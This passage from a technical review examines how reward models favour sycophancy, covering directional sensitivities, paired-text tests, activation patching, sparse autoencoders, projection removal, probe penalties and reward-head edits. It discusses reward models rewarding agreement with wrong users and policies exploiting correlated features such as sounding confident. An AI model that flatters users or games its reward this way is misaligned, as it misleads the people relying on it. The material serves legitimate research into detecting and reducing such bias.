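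We can apply the same reasoning to agreement, though more speculatively. If its direction contains as much of the shared component as the other two, only 0.087 of its cosine of 0.340 is due to agreement itself. In ArmoRM, the shared part would be 0.071 of agreement's 0.074, leaving almost nothing. However, verbosity's cosine in ArmoRM is negative, so the shared component can't be equally strong in every direction unless ArmoRM strongly penalizes verbosity.

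All six Skywork cosines are far larger than random directions would give, but this comparison doesn't help here because a shared component would raise all six.

The shared component may be general quality. Nadaf also computed directions for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity from pairs of preferred and rejected replies, and in Skywork the cosines between these four directions ranged from 0.534 to 0.917. So Skywork's activations near the output differ in much the same way whatever made one reply better than the other. If the replies chosen to illustrate confidence, hedging and agreement were also better written or more complete than their counterparts, each direction would reflect that difference too.

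A cosine near −1 between the confidence and hedging directions would rule out a large shared component, and a positive cosine would confirm one.

### Paired texts give the opposite sign

The library also includes a test that doesn't use activations. It scores two versions of a reply that are meant to differ in one respect, and subtracts the neutral version's score from the biased version's. Nadaf summarises the results as Cohen's d, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences:

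| Property | Neutral version | Biased version | Pairs | Skywork d | ArmoRM d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Normal length | Same content at 3 to 4 times the length | 3 | −1.13 | −0.02 |
| Confidence | Hedged | Authoritative, same content | 2 | −2.08 | +2.40 |
| Formatting | Plain prose | Headers and bullet points | 2 | −0.95 | +0.91 |
| Sycophancy | Honest correction | Flattering agreement with a false claim | 2 | −5.82 | −11.92 |

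In Skywork, the signs for length, confidence and sycophancy are the opposite of the direction-based results for verbosity, confidence and agreement, if we match the properties in that order.

The large d of −5.82 mostly reflects how similar the two differences were, because it comes from only two pairs. If the score fell by 0.88 on one pair and 1.12 on the other, d would be about −5.9. Falls of 0.088 and 0.112 would give the same d, but they would hardly matter in a model whose scores typically differ by several units. The Skywork results are also not statistically significant. A t-test using the sample standard deviation gives p-values of about 0.08 for sycophancy, 0.19 for length and 0.21 for confidence. Nadaf describes these small default sets as diagnostic and recommends at least 30 pairs per property.

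The sycophancy pairs also change several things at once. The biased version is flattering, agrees with the user and is false, while the neutral version is none of these. A reward model that scored responses only on correctness would also penalise the biased version.

The conflict is between two small sets of examples, not between evidence from activations and evidence from texts. As the earlier worked example showed, w · v at a linear head has the same sign as the difference between the two groups' average scores. So unless the final normalisation reversed the sign, Skywork gave the confident replies used to build v a higher average score than their counterparts. In the paired test, it gave the confident replies a lower average score. Looking at activations in the last layer therefore can't resolve the conflict.

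### Substantive agreement or a confounded direction

Nadaf argues that the two results are consistent because Skywork rewards substantive agreement, which correlates with correctness, but penalises flattering agreement. In the terms used earlier, the model would reward progressive sycophancy and penalise regressive sycophancy, as a good reward model should.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) scored three collections of human comparisons with a grader that accounts for whether the user's claim is valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest positive margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. A reward model that fitted such data well could therefore learn to reward agreement mainly when the user is right.

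The rival explanation, that the agreement direction is confounded, accounts for more of the results. Nadaf's reading explains why agreement and sycophancy have opposite signs, but length and confidence show the same reversal, and neither is related to the difference between substantive and flattering agreement. A component shared by all the directions would explain all three reversals and the matching signs for confidence and hedging. Chance is also a possible explanation, since the text test used so few pairs.

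An experiment could distinguish the two explanations. If Nadaf is right, fitting the agreement direction only to cases where the user is wrong should give a negative slope, and removing the component shared with the other five directions should leave a clear positive slope where the user is right. If the direction is confounded, removing that component should bring the agreement slope close to zero. Until someone runs such a test, the value of +1.002 is weak evidence that Skywork rewards agreement, and no evidence that it rewards agreement with users who are wrong.

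### ArmoRM has no single reward direction

The weights with which ArmoRM mixes its 19 scores come from a second network, the gate, which reads the activation at the end of the prompt. They add up to 1. Leaving out a further correction for bias, the final score is

$$r = \sum_{k=1}^{19} g_k(\text{prompt}) \; w_k \cdot h$$

where g_k is the gate's weight for objective k and w_k is that objective's weight vector. For any one prompt, this is a linear head whose weight vector is the weighted sum of the 19 vectors. A different prompt gives a different weight vector.

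Suppose there were only two objectives, and a unit step along v raised the first by 0.5 and lowered the second by 0.3. If the gate gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on one prompt, the score rises by 0.42, and if it gives them 0.2 and 0.8 on another, the score falls by 0.14. If we instead used a plain average of the two vectors, we would predict a rise of 0.10 for both prompts.

ArmoRM's cosines rely on such an average, but its slopes include the gate because they come from the model's actual score. The ratio of slope to cosine therefore varies by more than a factor of two in ArmoRM. For example, agreement has a larger cosine than confidence (0.074 versus 0.062) but only about half the slope. In ArmoRM, unlike in Skywork, the slope adds information beyond the cosine and is the better measure.

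The gate also complicates sycophancy tests in particular, because the user's opinion is part of the prompt and adding it can change the weights of the 19 objectives. The gap between two replies' scores could then change because correctness, for example, gets more weight, even if no objective responds to agreement. Recording the gate's weights with and without the opinion would show how much of the change comes from the reweighting.

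### Attribution and activation patching

Nadaf's main finding is that a simple way of dividing up the score, which Nadaf calls linear attribution, doesn't predict the results of interventions. Each of the 32 layers has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. The final activation is the sum of the initial embedding and the outputs of these 64 components. Linear attribution multiplies each term in this sum by w to get its share of the score.

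To test it, Nadaf took one pair of replies for each of three quality dimensions. In each run, activation patching replaced one component's output on the preferred reply with its output on the rejected reply. The size of the change in score was then compared with the size of the component's attribution, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical:

| Dimension | Skywork | ArmoRM |
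|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

On Skywork's helpfulness pair, attribution ranked the last three MLPs highest, with 5.60 for the last one. Patching ranked the first MLP highest, with an effect of 30.31, and the late MLPs had effects close to zero.

This more likely comes from how the library copies activations than from the redundancy Nadaf proposes. The library copies activations position by position for as far as both texts extend, and two replies usually differ in length. If the rejected reply is shorter, the preferred reply's last token keeps its original activation. The reward head reads only that token, so patching the last MLP then has no effect. In Nadaf's explanation, parallel paths compensate when patching removes a late MLP's contribution. But only normalisation and the reward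 head come after the last MLP, so no later component can compensate for it.

The same copying rule may exaggerate the effects of early layers. Position 40, for example, usually holds different words in the two replies, so patching the first MLP mixes information about one reply's words into the other. This could explain why patching it had an effect of 30.31, nearly five times the typical difference between two helpfulness replies. Because there is also only one pair per dimension, the correlations are weak evidence about how either model forms its scores.

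These results are even weaker evidence about gradients, because linear attribution isn't a gradient. It counts only what a component adds directly to the final activation, while a gradient also includes the component's influence on later layers. The fair test of a gradient is to compare attribution patching with activation patching. In the language model experiments described earlier, which made that comparison, agreement was much closer than it was here.

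The finding does support a narrower warning against computing the cosine between w and a direction taken from an early or middle layer. Nadaf multiplied the activation at each layer by w, and found that the difference between preferred and rejected replies reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the network in Skywork, and between 64% and 78% of the way through in ArmoRM, depending on the dimension. Before that point, much of the information that will determine the score lies along directions other than w, which later layers convert into reward. A gradient can detect this information even though a cosine with w misses it.

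### Directions found without labels

So far the researcher has chosen the property first and then looked for its direction. A sparse autoencoder works the other way round. It is a small network trained to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, drawn from a large learned dictionary. If f_i is the strength of feature i in an activation and d_i is its direction, then at a linear head

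$$r \approx \sum_i f_i \,(w \cdot d_i) + \text{constant}$$

One unit of the feature raises the score by w · d_i. A researcher can rank thousands of features by this product and read the texts that activate the highest-ranked ones to find out what those features represent. Reward-lens includes this calculation, but Nadaf has not yet run it on Skywork or ArmoRM.

In similar work, researchers trained autoencoders with 32,000 features at each of six layers of an older preference model. The model has about 7 billion parameters and was trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons of chatbot replies. Removing every feature in turn would have taken too long, so the researchers used averaged gradients to select 300 candidates, then removed these one at a time to measure the exact change in score.

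Some of these features concerned giving way to the user. On four simple factual questions, the assistant scored much higher when it said that it had been wrong and the user was right. Removing one feature for "I stand corrected" and two for "You're right" lowered the score, but didn't reverse the whole increase. Because this test intervened on features that respond to specific phrases, it is better evidence that the model used such phrases than a cosine would be. But the model also gave a higher score to a correct answer followed by "Thank you. No problem!", so it may simply have rewarded pleasant phrases that are rare in its training data. The model was also weak, and the result may not apply to newer ones.

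*SAFER* (2025) applied autoencoders to reward models to study safety. It ranked features by how much more active they were on chosen responses than on rejected ones, and used the ranking to decide which training pairs to corrupt or clean. Small changes to the data worsened or improved safety without reducing general chat performance. This is evidence that the ranking finds influential training examples, but a difference in activity alone doesn't establish that the reward head uses a feature.

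Autoencoder features also come without names. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) therefore reserves one coordinate for each named property, including sycophancy, when training an autoencoder on the differences between preferred and rejected responses. It trains the length coordinate to follow natural differences in word count, and sets that coordinate's direction using rewrites that lengthen or shorten a response. A separate training term captures whatever all the rewrites have in common, to keep it out of the named properties. The confidence and hedging directions in Skywork appear to lack this protection.

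### Features of the preference data

Researchers can also look for sycophancy in the comparisons a reward model learns from. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the differences between the text embeddings of paired responses from seven preference datasets. Each autoencoder had 32 features, about four of which were active for any pair. They used logistic regression to estimate how each feature related to the annotators' choices, controlling for the difference in word count.

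Predicting preferences from these few features gave, on average, 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. But the same feature could have opposite effects in different datasets. Reddit users preferred responses that took a critical stance and emphasised negative consequences, while annotators for a dataset called Community Alignment preferred responses that didn't. In HH-RLHF, expressing uncertainty or deflecting lowered a response's chance of winning by 14 percentage points. Two reward models trained on different mixtures of data can therefore be expected to differ in the sign they give a feature, as Skywork and ArmoRM did on confidence. Movva and colleagues caution that their features correlate with annotators' choices but may not cause them, although a reward model can learn the correlation in either case.

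In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tested whether such an audit can predict what a model will learn. They trained an autoencoder on activations from layer 24 of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and grouped related features into clusters. They measured which clusters were more active on chosen than on rejected responses in Dolci, an open preference dataset. They then trained the model on Dolci with DPO and compared its responses before and after. The predicted changes explained 90% of the variance in the observed changes across clusters. When they made separate predictions for particular kinds of prompt, the figure fell to 58%, partly because many of these kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data.

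The predictions for particular kinds of prompt still revealed a problem that an overall average would probably have hidden. On speculative physics questions, the chosen responses tended to be sycophantic, and after training the model more readily adopted the user's framing instead of correcting it. Bhalla and colleagues found little clearly sycophantic data elsewhere in Dolci, and DPO training only slightly changed the model's already high results on general sycophancy benchmarks.

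Yang and colleagues reached a compatible result by projecting training texts onto sycophancy directions in three families of language models. In two of the families, preference datasets were about as sycophantic on average as instruction-tuning datasets. In all three, the four most sycophantic datasets were instruction-tuning datasets.

Neither result measures a reward score, but the physics example is relevant to testing one. A reward model trained on Dolci might favour sycophancy only when the user proposes a speculative theory. In that case, a test set of ordinary trivia questions would give an average S close to zero.

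## Removing or penalising the direction inside the reward model

In an intervention, the researcher changes the reward model's activations, often by a large amount, and sees which responses the edited model prefers. A gradient only predicts how the score would respond to such a change. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) points out that removing a property can show that the output depends on it, which a probe can't.

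In published experiments, removing an agreement direction from five reward models did little to reduce their preference for a user's wrong answer, but subtracting a probe's output from the score did reduce sycophancy. These results are compatible because subtraction can reduce sycophancy even if the original score never depended on the direction.

### Projection removal

Projection removal subtracts from an activation its component along the probe direction p:

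$$h' = h - \alpha (p \cdot h)\, p$$

A strength α of 1 removes the component completely. With a linear head, the new score is

$$r' = r - \alpha (p \cdot h)(w \cdot p)$$

The factor w · p is the directional sensitivity S. In the earlier example with w = (0.5, 2, −1) and p = (0.6, 0.8, 0), S is 1.9. If a sycophantic reply's projection is 0.5 higher than its candid counterpart's, removing the direction completely reduces the sycophantic reply's lead by 0.95. The gradient already predicts this reduction exactly. The intervention also shows whether the reduction changes which reply scores higher, which depends on everything else in the two scores.

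Editing the reward head's weights has the same effect as editing every activation:

$$w' = w - \alpha (w \cdot p)\, p$$

At strength α, the new sensitivity is (1 − α) × S. A strength of 0.5 halves the original sensitivity, and a strength above 1 reverses its sign, so the model penalises what it used to reward.

In the example, removing the direction completely gives w' = (−0.64, 0.48, −1). The first weight changes sign, which also alters the effect of any other property that moves the first coordinate. More generally, removal alters the effect of every property whose direction overlaps with p.

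If p is a difference of means, removing it completely from the input to a linear head makes the two groups' average scores exactly equal on the texts used to fit p. This happens with any two groups of texts, so the result is informative only on texts that were not used to fit p.

The effect of removing the direction at an earlier layer is harder to predict. Setting the projection to zero may take the activation outside its normal range, so setting the projection to its average for candid replies is safer. Later layers may also recover the information. Fel and colleagues used least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) during training to erase information about the background of bird pictures from layer 9 of an image model. LEACE makes the group means equal while allowing for the natural spread of the activations. A new linear probe at layer 9 then had an AUROC of only 0.59, but a nonlinear probe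 stayed above 0.98, and linear probes worked again within two layers. Only the reward head follows the last layer, so later layers can't recover information erased there.

### Length, uncertainty and position

Fein and colleagues applied projection removal to five reward models. Three are Skywork-Reward-V2 models, built on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 0.6B. The fourth is an AllenAI model built on Llama 3.1 8B, and the fifth is an older, smaller model built on DeBERTa. The researchers used difference-of-means directions at the last layer, with α = 1 in all but one experiment.

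To test for length bias, they compared correct solutions to school mathematics problems with incorrect ones. The correct solutions had a concise version, averaging 171 words, and a longer rewrite, averaging 477. The incorrect solutions averaged 184 words. An unbiased model should choose the correct solution equally often whether it is concise or long.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution wins | Long correct solution wins | Long solution wins after removal |
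|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa favoured long solutions, while the four newer models penalised them. Removing the direction reduced the gap in every model, although the reduction in Skywork-V2 Llama was not statistically significant. The newer models' accuracy on concise solutions changed by less than one percentage point.

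The uncertainty direction came from answers with and without the opening "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Adding this opening to the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. After the direction was removed, the effect of adding the opening ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 3.6.

Position results were less consistent. On four-option mathematics questions, the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points, but Skywork-V2 Llama's stayed at about 7.6.

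Removing the directions barely reduced general accuracy. On RewardBench 2, which tests whether a model prefers better responses to a wide range of prompts, the five models averaged 70.1% before any removal, 69.3% with the length or position direction removed, and 70.1% with the uncertainty direction removed.

But these successes don't show that each direction represented only the named property. In one Skywork model, removing the uncertainty direction cut the average score difference between chosen and rejected responses on RewardBench 2 from 20.2 to 5.2, while accuracy at ranking them changed by only 0.1 points. A direction for hedging alone is unlikely to account for three quarters of the score difference, so this one probably also represented something like general quality, as Nadaf's directions may have done. The smaller differences would also weaken the training signal for a policy unless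 the developer rescaled the scores.

### Removing the agreement direction

Fein and colleagues' regressive and progressive rates, whose ideal values are 0% and 100%, cover only the questions that each model answered correctly without the user's suggestion:

| Reward model | Favours a wrong user's answer (regressive) | Favours a right user's answer (progressive) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
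| AllenAI Llama 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

These rates are direct evidence that a user's opinion changes the scores. DeBERTa often switched away from a correct answer even after the user endorsed it, so the extra sentence may disrupt its scores more generally.

Fein and colleagues then built an agreement direction from replies to a user who writes "I think the answer is" followed by an option. One reply in each pair gives the user's option and the other gives a different one. After removing this direction, they measured how often each model switched to a wrong user's answer on questions it had answered correctly, and to a right user's answer on questions it had answered incorrectly. Averaged over four datasets with equal weight, the results were:

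| Reward model | Switches to a wrong user's answer, before → after | Switches to a right user's answer, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67% → 64% | 44% → 29% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 52% → 50% | 82% → 28% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 0.6B | 46% → 35% | 47% → 26% |
| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B | 29% → 24% | 39% → 27% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 8B | 26% → 18% | 44% → 26% |
| Average | 44% → 38% | 51% → 27% |

Harmful switches fell by about 6 percentage points and helpful ones by 24. Both rates improved in none of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. The worst result was for the AllenAI model on mathematics questions, where harmful switches rose from 75.6% to 88.7% and helpful ones fell from 96.3% to 27.6%.

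Some loss of helpful switches was unavoidable. In both columns the reward model switches from its own first choice to the user's answer, so an edit that makes it depend less on the user should lower both rates. Harmful switches fell surprisingly little. The models may have had weaker preferences on the questions they got wrong, which would make those choices easier to change, but this is a guess. The progressive rate on questions the model can already answer would better measure collateral damage, because there the reward model can choose correctly without the user's answer.

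### Why the removal failed

Fein and colleagues classify sycophancy as a high-complexity bias, which means it is hard to remove with a simple linear correction. They suggest this is because agreement lies along the same directions as useful signals. The results fit this explanation, but also two others.

Removing a direction p can leave a preference for agreement on some questions, because agreement can change the activations differently from question to question. A linear head cannot make the effect of agreement depend on the question, but the layers before it can. Suppose the agreeing reply leads by 3 on one question and trails by 1 on another, for an average lead of 1. If both pairs differ equally along p, and removing p subtracts 1 from each lead, the leads become 2 and −2. The average is now zero, but the model still prefers the agreeing reply to the first question.

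*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) instructed a language model to be sycophantic or not and measured how much this changed its preference between stored sycophantic and normal answers. Over 64 questions, replacing only the activations' component along a sycophancy direction removed 30% of the effect, and replacing everything except that component removed 49%. A single direction therefore missed much of the behaviour, although this may not be true of a reward model's last layer.

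If the direction overlaps with useful signals, that would explain the heavy loss of helpful switches. *THESIS-MoE* found a similar trade-off in language models, where subtracting a sycophancy direction from every token reduced sycophancy but consistently made the models retain less knowledge. It attributes this harm more to the indiscriminate subtraction than to the direction itself, and proposes intervening only when sycophancy is present and in proportion to its strength.

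Fein and colleagues also tried repeated removal, known as iterative nullspace projection. They trained a linear classifier on the last layer's activations, removed the direction it used, and trained another. For uncertainty, the first classifier had an AUROC between 0.81 and 1.00, depending on the reward model, and the second had one between 0.52 and 0.56. One direction therefore captured nearly all the linear information about hedging. Results were similar for position, and for length in most models, but the second length classifier still reached 0.77 in Skywork-V2 Qwen 0.6B.

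For sycophancy, even the first classifier reached only 0.49 to 0.77. It had to distinguish agreement with a wrong user from agreement with a right one, while the direction Fein and colleagues removed separated agreement from disagreement. The classifier's weak performance therefore doesn't show that agreement itself lacks a clear direction.

The result supports a narrower form of the overlap explanation. If no linear function of the activations can separate justified from unjustified agreement, it will be hard to reduce one with a linear edit without also reducing the other. But the classifier pooled activations from different questions, and variation between questions could hide a consistent difference within each one. Reward comparisons are between responses to the same question, so the pooled test may underestimate how well a linear function can separate the two kinds of agreement in those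 comparisons.

Across the five models, those with higher AUROC generally favoured wrong users' answers less often. Skywork-V2 Qwen 8B had the highest AUROC and favoured these answers least often, while DeBERTa had the lowest AUROC and favoured them most often. The two rankings differ only in the order of the AllenAI and smaller Qwen models. We would expect this pattern if telling right users from wrong ones helps a reward model avoid sycophancy, but five models are too few to establish that.

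The third explanation is that the direction was poor. The published template for the pairs doesn't specify how often the suggested answer was correct, and this could determine the result. Suppose again that agreement adds 0.4 to the score and correctness adds 1.6. Complete removal then has very different effects depending on the users in the probe's data:

| Users in the probe's data | Lead of the agreeing reply, user wrong | Lead of the agreeing reply, user right |
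|---|---|---|
| No removal | −1.2 | +2.0 |
| Half right, half wrong | −1.6 | +1.6 |
| All right | −1.2 | 0 |
| All wrong | 0 | +2.0 |

Removal works perfectly when the probe is trained on a balanced mix of right and wrong users. If every user in the training data is wrong, removal makes sycophancy worse. If every user is right, removal destroys the preference for justified agreement and does nothing about wrong users. This last result loosely resembles the published one, which is enough to make a confounded direction a serious possibility. The resemblance is only loose because the published rate of helpful switches covers questions that the reward model itself got wrong.

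The experiment can't separate these explanations, so it doesn't rule out a linear correction for sycophancy. It tested one direction per probe dataset, at one layer and at full strength. Strength can matter a lot. When Fein and colleagues removed directions for stated confidence, the correlation between confidence and correctness in one Qwen model rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at α = 1, but fell to 0.01 at α = 1.5. A good next experiment would fit the agreement direction to equal numbers of right and wrong users and report how much each pair's score difference changes. If those changes varied widely, that would suggest that the direction differs between questions, while a clear improvement would mean that the original direction was the problem.

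### Subtracting a probe's output from the score

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a probe on a reward model's activations and used its output as a penalty:

$$\hat{R} = R - \lambda S_{\text{probe}}$$

Here R is the original reward, and S_probe is the probe's output before the sigmoid, which is positive for responses the probe classifies as sycophantic. S_probe is a different quantity from the directional sensitivity S.

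The probe's data came from four sources:

- 100 examples from multiple-choice surveys about language research, in which any agreement counted as sycophantic
- 100 examples about the sentiment of film reviews, in which a reply counted as sycophantic only if the user and the reply were both wrong
- 106 answers to open questions, such as whether to agree that 2 + 2 = 5 if it makes someone happy
- 92 comments on poems that the user claimed to like or dislike

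They added the film reviews because a probe trained only on the surveys penalised all agreement, including agreement with true statements. They chose layer 16, where the probe classified 94% of test examples correctly.

The researchers tested the penalty on comments about poems. The language model OpenChat-3.5 wrote up to 32 comments per request, and the researchers selected the one with the highest reward. GPT-4 judged whether the selected comment became more positive when the user claimed to like the poem, and when the user claimed to dislike it. The positivity gap is the percentage of comments that became more positive in the first case minus the percentage in the second. It is 0 if the user's opinion has no effect and 100 percentage points if the comments follow that opinion completely.

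As the number of candidate comments increased, the positivity gap grew under the original reward from UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter model, and shrank under the penalised reward. The growth is good behavioural evidence that UltraRM favours this kind of sycophancy, and the reduction is evidence that the probe detects something related to that sycophancy.

Neither result shows that UltraRM's original score used the probe's direction. Suppose, for simplicity, that the probe takes as input the same final activation as a linear reward head with weights w, and let β be the probe's weight vector. The penalised reward then has weights w − λβ. If w and β are perpendicular, the original score doesn't depend on the probe's direction, so projecting out that direction wouldn't change the score. But the penalty would still lower the score of every response that the probe classifies as sycophantic.

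With a second reward model, Starling-RM, selecting comments by the original reward already reduced the positivity gap, so the model did not reward sycophancy in this test. Adding the penalty still reduced the gap further.

The penalty was also large. Papadatos and Freedman chose λ so that the penalty's standard deviation across comments on one poem averaged 75% of the original reward's. If the two were uncorrelated, the penalty would account for about 36% of the variance in the new reward. A reasonably accurate probe with that much influence can change which comment scores highest, whatever the original model rewards.

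The probe may have detected strong opinions rather than sycophancy. In the poem data, the sycophantic comments were positive or negative to match the user, while the non-sycophantic ones were more neutral, so a probe for strong opinions could tell them apart. Selecting neutral comments would also shrink the positivity gap. Testing the probe on enthusiastic comments about poems that the user dislikes would help rule this out. Papadatos and Freedman leave the effect on general performance to future work.

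### Editing the reward head

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) edits the reward head using pairs of good ("gold") and deliberately flawed ("hacked") responses. Its benchmark has 1,203 pairs in 13 subcategories. Most concern law, policy and compliance, and in these the two responses are nearly equal in length.

For each of eight reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, they chose the three or four professional subcategories on which the model did worst in the training data. Each had 18 to 20 training pairs. They kept only the pairs on which the model scored the hacked response higher, and averaged the differences between the two final activations to get one direction per subcategory. The edit then acts on all these directions together:

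$$w' = w - \alpha P w$$

where P is the matrix that projects onto the space they span.

On held-out pairs from the target subcategories, the edit raised the share in which the gold response scored higher from 62.3% to 86.2%, averaged across the published results for the eight models. The paper's text gives a smaller gain of 21.1 points. The edit also beat two fine-tuning baselines, though these used at most 942 pairs and kept the reward head frozen. On the other subcategories, results improved slightly in five models and declined slightly in three, although the text reports an improvement in all eight.

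Only one of the 13 subcategories, "user-aligned reasoning", closely matches sycophancy as defined here. In it, the hacked response changes its legal reasoning to suit the outcome the user seems to want. Liu and colleagues also class added legal disclaimers and missing caveats as sycophantic, but neither necessarily depends on the user's opinion.

User-aligned reasoning was a target for only two models. For the 1.8-billion-parameter InternLM2, the direction came from 10 pairs, and the model's combined success rate on the three "sycophantic" subcategories rose from 63.3% to 83.8%. For RM-Mistral, the direction came from three pairs, and the combined rate rose from 78.6% to 87.6%, but fine-tuning reached 93.8%.

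The unedited Skywork model that Nadaf studied preferred the gold response in 69 of 70 held-out pairs (98.6%) in this subcategory. This is consistent with Nadaf's two text pairs but not with the positive steering slope for agreement. However, the user-aligned responses also contained worse reasoning, so the model may simply have preferred correct answers.

HARVE's directions are unsuitable for testing whether a model generally rewards a property, because Liu and colleagues kept only pairs with a positive difference in score. With a linear head, the average activation difference across such pairs must point partly along w, even if the differences are random noise. They found that the average cosine with w rose from −0.05 for all pairs to 0.24 for the selected ones and concluded that the selected pairs better isolate what the model rewards, but selecting pairs this way guarantees a positive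 cosine.

For RM-Mistral, the three selected pairs were misleading. They gave a cosine of +0.05 for user-aligned reasoning, but the cosine over all 20 training pairs was −0.17, so the model penalised such reasoning on average. The edit therefore targeted a few mistakes by a model with no general preference for this kind of sycophancy. For InternLM2, the cosine over all 20 pairs was +0.32, which is better evidence of a real preference.

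The edit also does more than remove the directions. The chosen values of α ranged from 1.10 to 2.50, so every edited model penalises the directions it used to reward. At 2.50, the sensitivity along them becomes −1.5 times its original value. Part of HARVE's success therefore comes from adding a new preference, as with Papadatos and Freedman's penalty.

Liu and colleagues also split each hacking direction into a style component and a remainder. In the target subcategories, removing only the style component lowered the success rate by 0.8 points on average, removing only the remainder raised it by 5.3, and removing the whole direction raised it by 16.7. They interpret this as evidence that the components interact. However, the effects of removing each part don't add up to the effect of removing the whole even if the score is perfectly linear, because removing a diagonal direction isn't the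 same as removing its horizontal and vertical parts separately.

### Interpreting failed and successful removals

If removing a direction doesn't reduce sycophancy, the researcher should first check whether the removal changed the scores. At a linear head, if S is near zero, removal barely changes the scores, so the failure shows only that the score doesn't depend on that direction. If the scores changed substantially but the model still prefers responses that agree with users who are wrong, other directions must be contributing. Neither result shows that the model is free of sycophancy. The researcher can measure sycophancy from the model's choices without using a direction.

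If completely removing the direction at a linear head reduces sycophancy on new texts, the score depended on that direction, but the direction may represent something broader than sycophancy. For example, removing the direction of w itself would give every response the same score, which would eliminate every preference, including the one for sycophancy. A convincing result therefore requires that justified agreement and general accuracy survive, and that removing directions for other properties affects sycophancy less. A successful penalty, or a successful edit with α above 1, is weaker evidence about the original score because either can create a preference that was not there.

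Removing a property's effect on scores in test data also doesn't guarantee a better policy. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) analyse edits that estimate how much a reward depends on one measured feature, such as length or sycophancy, and subtract that dependence. This guarantees zero linear dependence on the feature in the data used for the estimate. But a policy trained on the edited reward writes different responses, and the feature may again predict the score in those. The policy may also switch to exploiting a correlated feature, for example by sounding more confident.

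Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed only on the original test data can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or lowers the true quality of the policy's responses. None of the 30 published mitigation papers they surveyed reported enough evidence to rule out both failures. They recommend using the edited reward to select responses from, or to train, at least two different policies, and then measuring the length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness of the resulting responses.

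## Edited responses and policies trained on the reward

A researcher can test a reward model for sycophancy without looking at its activations, either by editing a text and scoring it again or by optimising a policy against the reward and seeing how its responses change. Neither method uses a probe direction or a gradient, so the results of either can contradict a directional sensitivity. However, an edit usually changes more than the property under test, and a trained policy's responses depend on the policy's starting point as well as the reward.

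### Three kinds of edit

The user who thinks that water boils at 100 °C on the summit of Everest might get the reply "It's about 70 °C". Changing this to "You may know better than I do, but I make it about 70 °C" adds deference without changing the answer. Changing "70" to "100" makes the reply agree with the user, but also makes it wrong. Changing the user's claim from 100 °C to 70 °C changes only whether the reply agrees, because its wording stays the same.

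Editing the user's claim is the cleanest test of agreement. Let A be the right answer and B the wrong one, each written as a plain statement that doesn't mention the user. The researcher scores both under a prompt x_A, in which the user suggests A, and a prompt x_B, in which the user suggests B. The average effect of agreement is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big[r(x_A, A) - r(x_A, B)\big] - \big[r(x_B, A) - r(x_B, B)\big]\Big)$$

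Suppose again that agreement adds 0.4 to the score and correctness adds 1.6. The correct reply, A, leads B by 2.0 if the user suggests A and by 1.2 if the user suggests B. Half the difference between these leads is 0.4, the effect of agreement. Correctness, length and style cancel because the same two replies appear under both prompts. Each prompt's arbitrary offset also cancels because it adds equally to both replies' scores. But changing the user's suggestion can't test for flattery or deference, which are in the wording of the reply.

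### Early evidence from a preference model

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* provided early evidence that human preference data, and a preference model trained partly on such data, can favour sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these comparisons predicted the human choice in 71.3% of held-out pairs. A 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data reached about 72%, so the 23 features seem to cover most of what made people prefer a response.

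No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one, and truthfulness also helped. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a rise from 50% to 56% corresponds to a score difference of 0.24, so the incentive to agree was small. The link between agreement and winning is also a correlation in existing responses, so a property missing from the list could account for part of it.

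The comparison mentioned earlier, between Claude 2's ordinary preference model and a "non-sycophantic" version, comes closer to an edit. The two had identical weights, and the researchers changed only the second one's prompt, adding a dialogue where the user explicitly asks for truthful responses. Best-of-N selection (keeping the highest-scoring of N responses) gave more truthful responses with that addition. The preference model could therefore rank truthful responses higher, but did so less reliably when the prompt didn't ask for truth.

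Stronger optimisation against the ordinary version increased some forms of sycophancy and decreased others, which a single number for the model's dependence on sycophancy would not have shown.

### Rewriting twice

To test how a reward model scores deference or flattery, the researcher has to edit the reply itself, usually by asking a language model to rewrite it. The rewriter usually makes other changes too, such as correcting typos and tidying the formatting, and these may also affect the reward model's score.

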